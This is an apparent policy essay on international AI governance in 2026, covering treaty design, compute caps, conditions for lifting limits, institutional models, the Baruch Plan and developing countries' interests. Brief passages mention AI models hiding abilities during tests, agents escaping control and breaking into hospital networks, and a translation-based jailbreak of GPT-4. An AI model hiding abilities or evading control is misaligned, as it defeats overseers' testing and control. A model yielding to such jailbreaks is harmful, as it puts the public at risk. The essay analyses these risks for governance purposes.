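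UN human rights chief Volker Türk backed the idea in September and also called for independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). In November, CeSIA said the Paris Declaration lacked means of enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). With less than four weeks of 2026 left, neither the UN resolution nor the ministers' statement appears to exist.

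The campaign found some agreement about the dangers. Participants in six workshops repeatedly named weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. Writing rules against them is harder. One of the campaign's example rules would prohibit AI systems that can significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorization. Negotiators would have to decide how much improvement is significant, and whether a manager could authorize a year of improvements in advance.

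In late November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)). Speaking at a summit in Barbados, he also asked for independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). States had just missed his 2026 deadline for starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. A year may be enough for a framework, but only if countries leave the hardest limits for later.

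### How governments could lose the option

The main argument against postponing limits is that they may become impossible. In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. He assumes they would use a system like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, with capped training runs and monitored chips. He describes 15 ways they could lose that option, in four groups.

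| What could go wrong | Evidence so far | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spread until nobody can track them | Smuggling, and rapid growth in the number of chips in smaller countries, though a few large data centers still hold most of the computing power | With difficulty |
| Limits on training stop working | The compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and researchers keep publishing ways to train one model across many sites | Almost impossible for better algorithms; difficult for scattered training |
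| A developer builds a catastrophically dangerous model | Companies are racing to automate AI research, and nobody can prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model | Almost impossible |
| Restraint becomes politically unacceptable | AI companies lobby against regulation, and investors are paying for data centers on the assumption that AI will keep improving | Company influence, yes; dependence on AI, with difficulty |

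These problems make one another worse. For example, if better methods reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model from 100,000 to 1,000, a thousand smuggled chips become enough to train one.

The evidence is strongest for the spread of chips and for better algorithms because researchers have measured both, although the estimates for algorithms are uncertain and span a wide range. The evidence is much weaker for a sudden, far more efficient way of building AI, which Barnett calls speculative. The political trends could also reverse, and Barnett accepts that job losses or misuse of AI might turn the public against AI development.

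Barnett doesn't predict when the window will close. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training a model what it will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early, because they may not realize the window has closed until afterward. But the same reasoning would have supported early action in any previous year, and it doesn't establish how much a government should sacrifice now.

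Barnett therefore recommends fairly cheap steps that wouldn't stop AI development. Governments would find existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and restrict exports of chipmaking machines. Companies would have to report what their models can do. He also wants small buyers to rent computing power from large data centers rather than own chips.

Other countries' ambitions conflict with parts of this plan. French President Emmanuel Macron told the UN in September that every region should develop its own computing power (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). Shared regional pools of AI chips, an idea from the summit in Barbados, would fit the plan better. They would give poorer countries access to computing power while keeping the chips in a few known places.

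### The case for waiting

At the same UN debate, Trump said of AI that the United States would "encourage it, not rein it in", while watching it closely. He was mainly defending American leadership, but a better reason to wait is that lawmakers who act early often regulate the wrong thing. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no special rules for general-purpose models. If the EU had adopted that draft quickly, its law would have had no special rules for the systems that now cause the most concern.

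Experience has also improved the proposals. A treaty written in 2024 might have required tests only before a model's public release, which would have missed the agent in the Medicare breach. Another year or two might produce monitoring devices that work in a full data center, or tests that a model can't detect. If a treaty failed because it came before these tools, governments could also be reluctant to try again.

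David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the problem in 1980. When a technology is new, people know too little about its effects to control it well. By the time they understand it, so many people depend on it that control is expensive. Waiting makes sense if governments can learn about the effects while they can still act on what they learn.

How long to wait also depends on how much acting costs. Suppose each year of delay carries a 1% chance of losing the ability to restrain AI, and some measure would remove this chance. A chip register that cost $1 billion a year would be worth starting now if the ability to restrain AI was worth more than $100 billion. For a compute cap that cost $500 billion a year, that ability would have to be worth more than $50 trillion. If the chance were 20%, that figure would fall to $2.5 trillion. People who estimate the risk differently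 can therefore agree about the register and still disagree about the cap.

### How agreements change after states sign them

Many treaties put technical details in annexes or schedules that members can change without ratifying a new text. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds vote can speed up the cuts in chemicals that the treaty already covers, if it includes majorities of both developing and industrialized countries. The change binds all members, including those that voted against it. The original protocol only required countries to halve CFC use by the end of the century, but by 1992 its members had decided that industrialized countries should end it by 1996. Adding new chemicals requires an amendment, which each state can decline. The United States took six years to ratify the 2016 amendment that added hydrofluorocarbons.

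An AI treaty could let members lower a compute threshold by vote and add new kinds of restriction through separate protocols. But the United States and China would probably refuse to join a treaty that let other members tighten its limits against their wishes. If both had a veto, the threshold could become as hard to change as the rules on autonomous weapons. Lists also become outdated when nobody uses the procedure for updating them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first changed its list of chemicals in 2019, 20 months after attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that wasn't on it.

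Scheduled reviews don't guarantee that states will agree. The 2015 and 2022 reviews of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty both ended without a joint conclusion. Scher and colleagues propose a review conference every three years. If compute efficiency tripled each year and the parties didn't change the threshold between conferences, a training run at the limit would by the next conference achieve what takes 27 times as much compute today. Negotiators could instead make the threshold fall by two thirds each year unless the parties voted to stop it. Then, even if the parties deadlocked, the capability allowed under the threshold would stay roughly the same. The threshold would still be too loose if algorithms improved faster than expected, and too strict if they improved more slowly.

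Rules can also include capability triggers, which apply when a model can do something specific, such as copy itself to other computers. The EU combines the two approaches by letting the European Commission apply its rules for the largest models to a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its abilities are comparable. Capability triggers can fail if a model hides an ability during a test or testers find it too late. The signatories of the Paris Declaration promise evaluation methods that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities" (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

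A sunset clause ends an agreement on a fixed date unless the parties renew it. This makes a strict limit easier to accept, but it can leave a gap before a new agreement takes effect. The START treaty on nuclear weapons expired in December 2009, and its successor, New START, took effect 14 months later. In between, American and Russian inspectors had no treaty right to visit the other country's missile bases.

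Withdrawal clauses reassure governments that they can leave an agreement if their situation changes, but that is also when the other members most need them to stay. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, fearing Russia, gave notice that they would leave the landmine ban.

### When should a limit end?

Proposals for limiting AI usually describe the restrictions in much more detail than how they would end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, Finke considers how NATO's members and China, as parties to a hypothetical cap on training compute, might decide to raise or remove it.

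Whether a limit stays correct as AI changes depends on what the parties wanted it to achieve. They might fear losing control of AI, terrorists using it to start a pandemic, a breakdown of nuclear deterrence, or mass unemployment. Proof that a model can't escape its developer's control would satisfy a government worried about losing control, but not one worried about jobs.

Finke rates seven possible conditions on four qualities. He considers accuracy the most important, meaning how well a condition reflects whether the danger has fallen. Sovereignty comes second, and is each state's freedom to change course. Third is verifiability, or how clearly everyone can see that the parties have met the condition. Last is precedent, the condition's record in earlier treaties.

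| Condition for raising or ending the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the limit is permanent unless all parties agree to end it | Medium | High | Low | Low in Finke's text, medium in his table |
| A fixed time passes | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
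| States create a single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's preparations advance far enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body proposes the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Only progress in safety and preparedness gets a high rating for accuracy, but it is difficult to define. The parties could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of extinction, but governments might reject the estimate. The parties could instead require a model to resist every attempt to get harmful answers from it. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a system, and no one got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days, so a treaty based on the first result would have raised the limit too soon.

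People could also manipulate the other conditions. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause AI incidents on purpose. If the limit had a fixed end date, companies could prepare to race once it expired. If it ended only when every major power had joined a global project, one of them could prolong it by staying out.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could also leave after extraordinary events.

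START, which Finke considers perhaps the closest precedent, had longer terms.

| | START (1991) | New START (2010) | Finke's AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 15 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| Extension | 5 years | Up to 5 years | 2 years |
| Notice for withdrawal | 6 months | 3 months | 4 months |

Both nuclear treaties let a party leave if extraordinary events had "jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country. In practice, each government judges that for itself. Russia stopped taking part in New START in 2023 by announcing a suspension instead of using the exit clause. The treaty expired in February 2026.

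A shorter term makes sense for AI because a compute limit weakens over time. START's limit of 6,000 warheads per side was as strict in 2009 as in 1994. But if compute efficiency tripled each year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve in five years what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. The parties may not stay in an agreement for even five years, since a pause lasts less than 19 months in Gan's main scenario.

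Finke's plan is weakest in a deadlock. If the parties can't agree on either the conditions or an extension, the limit ends, so a government that wants to race can end it by refusing to agree. If the limit continued by default instead, a government that never wants to lift it could keep it in place the same way. Someone who fears extinction would accept that risk, but few governments would sign a treaty that one rival could make permanent.

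### What to fix now and what to leave for later

Some duties will remain useful whatever AI systems learn to do. Governments could already agree to report break-ins within days, give notice of very large training runs, and register large groups of chips, without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. The convention adopted after Chernobyl suggests that negotiators could finish negotiating at least the reporting duty within the year Guterres has asked for.

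States should also settle the voting rule at the start, because they rarely give up a veto once they have it. Parties to the UN climate convention have never agreed on a general voting rule, so three decades later they still make most decisions by consensus. A vote like the Montreal Protocol's would be better for updating technical limits, if the United States and China would accept it.

Compute thresholds, lists of forbidden abilities and the test results that should stop a release belong in annexes or later protocols. Each needs a deadline and a temporary rule that applies until the parties agree on a better one. Otherwise, states that dislike a limit can avoid it by prolonging the talks. Finke similarly adapts the ozone model of the Vienna Convention, which began with research and left restrictions for later. He would start with restrictions and set the conditions for lifting them later,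 because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

A ban on superintelligence is the hardest limit to postpone, since a protocol adopted after someone had built it might be useless. Governments that won't accept a ban now could still include in the agreement a procedure for halting a training run for, say, 90 days. They would have to decide in advance who could order the halt and what evidence the order would require, because a dispute over either could last longer than the training run.

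## How a baseline would fit into wider plans for governing AI, and who would have a say

States could agree on simple minimum duties before they build any wider system for governing AI. Stricter duties would need more support, including inspectors, shared scientific advice and a reason for countries without frontier models to take part. Plans for that wider system differ over how many institutions it needs and who would control them.

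### What each kind of institution would add

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies, which would assess the science, set and check standards, spread access to AI, and conduct safety research. Some people want states to go further and build advanced AI together.

| Task | Existing model | AI version | Use for a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
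| Assess the science | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | The UN's scientific panel on AI | Shared evidence about which dangers the duties should cover |
| Set standards and check them | IAEA | The standards body that Singapore has suggested | Common tests, and checks on whether states apply them |
| Spread benefits | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries | The UN Secretary-General's Global Fund for AI | A reason for states without frontier models to join |
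| Research safety together | CERN, the European physics laboratory | An international AI safety laboratory | Better tests and safeguards |
| Build AI together | Intelsat, a satellite network that many countries owned jointly | A joint project to build AGI | A lawful place for work that a ban would stop elsewhere |

The IPCC takes six or seven years to produce each full assessment. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that a report on AI written that slowly would be out of date by the time it appeared. The UN's AI panel reports every year, which solves part of the problem. But AI companies keep much of what they know about their models private, unlike climate scientists, who publish most of their work. The paper suggests that a scientific body could also keep a public register of new AI capabilities, as an existing clearinghouse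 does for genetically modified organisms. A baseline could supply information for that register by requiring companies to report what their tests find.

An IAEA for AI would have a much less clearly defined job than the original. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that nuclear energy depends on a well-defined set of techniques and on materials that only some countries have. Billions of people already use AI, so the new body would have to decide which systems are dangerous enough to control. Involving companies would also be difficult, because international organizations often resist giving them a direct role. The International Labour Organization is an exception. Each member country sends four delegates, two representing the government, one representing employers and one representing workers. An AI body could give seats to developers and public-interest groups in the same way, but the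 developers would then vote on their own rules.

CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. An AI safety laboratory couldn't publish everything, since a test that reveals how a model attacks power stations might also help an attacker. It would also need access to companies' models. Ho and colleagues think outsiders could develop many tests through the interface that customers use, but would need a model's weights to study its inner workings. They also worry that the laboratory would draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them, and suggest letting people work at both. Politicians sometimes use the comparison differently, as when European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of a "CERN for AI" in 2025 and meant shared computing power for European researchers and companies.

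The satellite consortium Intelsat began in 1964 with a small group of countries led by the United States, which at first held about 61% of the shares. The American share fell as more countries joined. In 2025 Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, proposed Intelsat as a model for an international project to build AGI, because it gave other countries a stake while leaving the United States much of the control. But a minority share would offer much less protection in an AGI project, because whoever controlled the AGI might be able to use it against the other owners, while a satellite only carries its owners' calls and broadcasts.

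### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority own the world's most dangerous nuclear facilities, a far more ambitious plan than a baseline. The idea came from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants wrote for the State Department. They believed that inspections alone couldn't prevent cheating, so their Atomic Development Authority would run the uranium mines, refineries and reactors that could contribute to a bomb, and conduct its own weapons research. It would spread its facilities among several countries so that no state gained too much if the system collapsed.

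Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had appointed to represent the United States, changed the plan before presenting it to the UN in June. He left mining and refining to private companies, removed the Security Council veto on nuclear matters, and promised swift punishment for violators.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the plan's stages favored the United States. A survey would first reveal the Soviet Union's nuclear resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. US Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held two cards, the secrecy of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress, and the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

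The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order: it would have banned nuclear weapons and required their destruction within three months, while keeping the veto. In December, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission supported the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect vetoed it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the much weaker IAEA opened in 1957.

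Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin was determined to have a bomb, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed which Soviet sites to attack. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

Yet the plan shows that a radical idea can become official policy when people are frightened enough. Skeptics may support it, but Zaidi and Dafoe warn that such support can be cynical and brief.

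This is only one case, and AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that mostly make full control harder. Governments ran the early nuclear programs, whereas private companies lead in AI and already earn large revenues from it. A country that can reliably retaliate gains little from more bombs, but nobody has identified a similar point at which more capable AI stops being useful. But Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers know more about each other and have less directly opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did.

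*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* finds that most researchers treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted controls may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Others still see promise in the original idea. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) considers national standards promising for governing how people deploy AI, but also revives the 1946 idea of international control.

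Negotiators of an AI baseline could repeat Baruch's mistake with a register of chips. If China had to declare every chip, including smuggled ones, before the United States accepted any limit on training, Washington could learn how far behind China was and then walk away. It would be fairer for each country to open one data center to the other on the same day, then two, and so on.

### One organization or many

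AI governance is already becoming a regime complex, a set of overlapping agreements and bodies with no single authority above them. In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, Csernatoni (2024) describes a web of competing initiatives and calls for enforceable commitments instead of symbolic gestures.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other fields to compare this arrangement with a central organization. A central body can have a lot of influence. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade restrictions for fear of conflicting with World Trade Organization rules. Separate bodies can work against one another, as when the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, while other agreements were meant to slow global warming. A central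 body is also cheaper for small countries and nonprofits, which can't afford to send experts to every meeting.

Large organizations take a long time to reach agreement. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. A central AI body would probably have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Companies that wanted to weaken its rules would have only one organization to lobby, and if it failed publicly, governments might be reluctant to try again. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than leaving governance split among separate organizations.

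With many international bodies to choose from, governments can take an issue to whichever one they expect to favor them. Rich countries did this with intellectual property, moving it from the UN's trade and development body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the objections of developing countries. Weaker states sometimes succeed too, as supporters of the landmine ban did, but Cihon and colleagues note that the United States has led most successful moves.

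The Carnegie Endowment expects AI to be governed by a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions, whatever anyone prefers, because the problems are too varied and the great powers too divided for one institution. It sees some advantages in this, such as letting nearly every country discuss principles at the UN while a smaller group deals with security. It recommends that countries agree on principles early to limit gaps and contradictions.

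Minimum duties would gain more from a single text than any other part of AI governance would. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Brazilian hospital's computer network. The company might have to describe the incident one way for European regulators and another way under the Paris Declaration, and Brazil might not be told at all. One treaty could define an incident for everyone and require the company's government to warn the affected country. Several organizations could continue to provide research, training and financial help, since overlapping training programs do little harm.

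### China's new organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, warning of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the organization's founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)).

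The founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization include China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian members in all. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) lists Ethiopia and Cameroon among the African members. The United States is not a member. The organization is independent of the UN, although Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. China celebrated the organization's launch in July, but no member appears to have announced that the agreement has entered into force.

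The organization appeals mainly to countries that feel left out of Western-led groups. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from Tsinghua CISS, a research center at a Chinese university, presents the organization as a stronger voice for the Global South and reports an offer of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries. According to TNW, an Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

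China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the organization's aims as promoting cooperation and guiding AI in a beneficial, safe and fair direction. The description mentions no duties for AI developers, so the organization does not yet set a baseline, but it could become the foundation for one. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, and if China accepted a testing rule in Shanghai, the rule could cover developers that have not signed the Paris Declaration.

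Two blocs might also write rival rules. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped found a separate network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Having two satellite networks mainly cost extra money, but if there were two safety standards for AI, developers could choose the easier one. Countries don't have to pick a side, however. Kazakhstan joined the Shanghai organization in July and signed the Finnish-Norwegian call in September. If both groups adopted the same short list of duties, their other disagreements would matter much less.

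### What states without frontier models want

In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none. People in those 118 countries still use AI, and an AI agent that escaped human control could break into their hospitals' computer systems. Their governments want a vote on the rules, access to the technology, and the ability to evaluate it for themselves.

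Singapore's foreign minister, Balakrishnan, told the UN that a country's stake in AI rules shouldn't depend on its wealth, weapons or AI models, as Garekar reports. Singapore is wealthy and has its own AI safety institute, so it needs influence more than aid.

Presidents William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, which the President of Finland published. According to the text, countries in every region should have "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation", and stronger oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. Kenya had already joined an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, as its only African founding member. South Africa used its G20 presidency in 2025 to promote an AI initiative for Africa. The call does not specify how a new institution would make decisions, so the signatures are better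 evidence of what the two countries want from AI than of how they would divide votes.

The Group of 77, or G77, is a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that often negotiates together at the UN. At a summit in Havana in 2023, it rejected technological monopolies and called for more technology transfer. Its members also broadly supported a Chinese-led UN resolution in 2024 on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. But its members' interests vary widely. Kenya, South Africa and Singapore all belong, as does the United Arab Emirates, which is building some of the world's largest data centers and may be less willing to accept limits on them.

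Helping more countries evaluate AI would improve safety everywhere. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated forbidden requests into Zulu and got OpenAI's GPT-4 to comply about half the time, though it refused nearly all of them in English. An attacker anywhere could exploit such a weakness with translation software, and testers in South Africa would be more likely to look for it.

Useful access to AI is harder to provide. Ho and colleagues suggest an international partnership that would buy or develop AI for countries that commercial developers neglect. Subscriptions for a million teachers and nurses at $20 a month would cost $240 million a year, a small sum for the AI industry. But a subscription is of little use in a clinic without reliable electricity, or in a language the model handles badly, so Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would do much for development.

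### Access in return for restraint

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear technology to countries that forgo nuclear weapons. Ho and colleagues suggest that access to safe, advanced AI could similarly reward countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI.

Suppliers can weaken an agreement that offers technology in exchange for restrictions if they make exceptions. In 2008, the main nuclear exporters agreed to allow civilian nuclear trade with India, which had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had tested nuclear weapons. India received much of what the treaty offers without giving up its weapons. If the United States sold advanced chips to a friendly country that rejected an AI baseline, other countries would have less reason to accept it.

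Most countries also have less to trade than they did in the nuclear bargain, because they have no frontier developers to restrain. They can still offer access to their markets, their votes at the UN, and a promise not to host developers who want to escape the rules. Their restraint would become more valuable if better algorithms let smaller countries build dangerous models.

Countries could share AI without spreading its most dangerous uses through an arrangement like the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which stores reactor fuel for countries that lose their normal supply. The bank gives countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants. An AI version could guarantee online access to a capable model without handing over its weights. An international body would need to manage the guarantee, because a country that relied on a single American or Chinese company could lose access during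 a diplomatic dispute.

Handing over an AI model's weights would carry a risk similar to one that nuclear planners misjudged in 1946. They expected to distribute "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, but such fuel turned out to be technically impossible. Safeguards on an AI model are no more reliable, since anyone with the weights can try to remove them.

The main objection to a wider bargain is that it could delay urgent safety rules. Governments adopted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982, but it took effect only in 1994, after they had rewritten rules on sharing the profits and technology of deep-sea mining. The United States still hasn't joined. In May 2025, members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement but postponed deciding how to share pathogens and the vaccines and other benefits that come from studying them. They had to settle this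 before they could open the agreement for signature.

In the ozone treaty, states fixed the duties first and later added the fund that helped bring in China and India. An AI agreement could follow the same order, with benefits in a separate protocol so that they don't delay the duties. Developing countries would have good reason to want a firm date for those benefits and money in advance. In 2009, rich countries promised them $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but didn't reach that amount until 2022.

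Voting rules could also balance the interests of a large membership against those of the few countries with frontier developers. The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in developing countries, normally decides by consensus. If that fails, a proposal needs support from both 60% of the participating countries and donors that provide 60% of the money. An AI body could require support from both a majority of its members and the countries that host most of the world's AI chips. Kenya and South Africa could then help block a rule written only for the United States and China, but they couldn't impose a limit on frontier developers by themselves. The United States might reject even this, since it would no longer have the final say over every change.

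### Before, after or alongside?

Some duties may need a new organization first, but a requirement to report AI break-ins does not. Each government would need an office that answers urgent messages, and an existing body could keep the list of contacts. The convention on nuclear accidents adopted after Chernobyl worked similarly, with the IAEA passing warnings between states.

Testing requirements and the institutions that support them could develop together. Countries could start by requiring tests under national law while a standards body worked on common tests. Funding and training should begin at the same time, because a country without qualified testers can't enforce a testing rule.

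A strict cap on training compute should take effect only once inspectors can check it. States could set up the inspectorate earlier, as they did with the IAEA, and give it authority over AI training later. They can set up a joint laboratory even later, unless they ban the most dangerous research everywhere else and want one place where it can continue.

An agreement that starts early with a few duties could still leave most countries with rules they had no part in writing. Its founders could reduce that risk by letting any state join on the same terms and giving new members a vote before the group adopts stricter duties.
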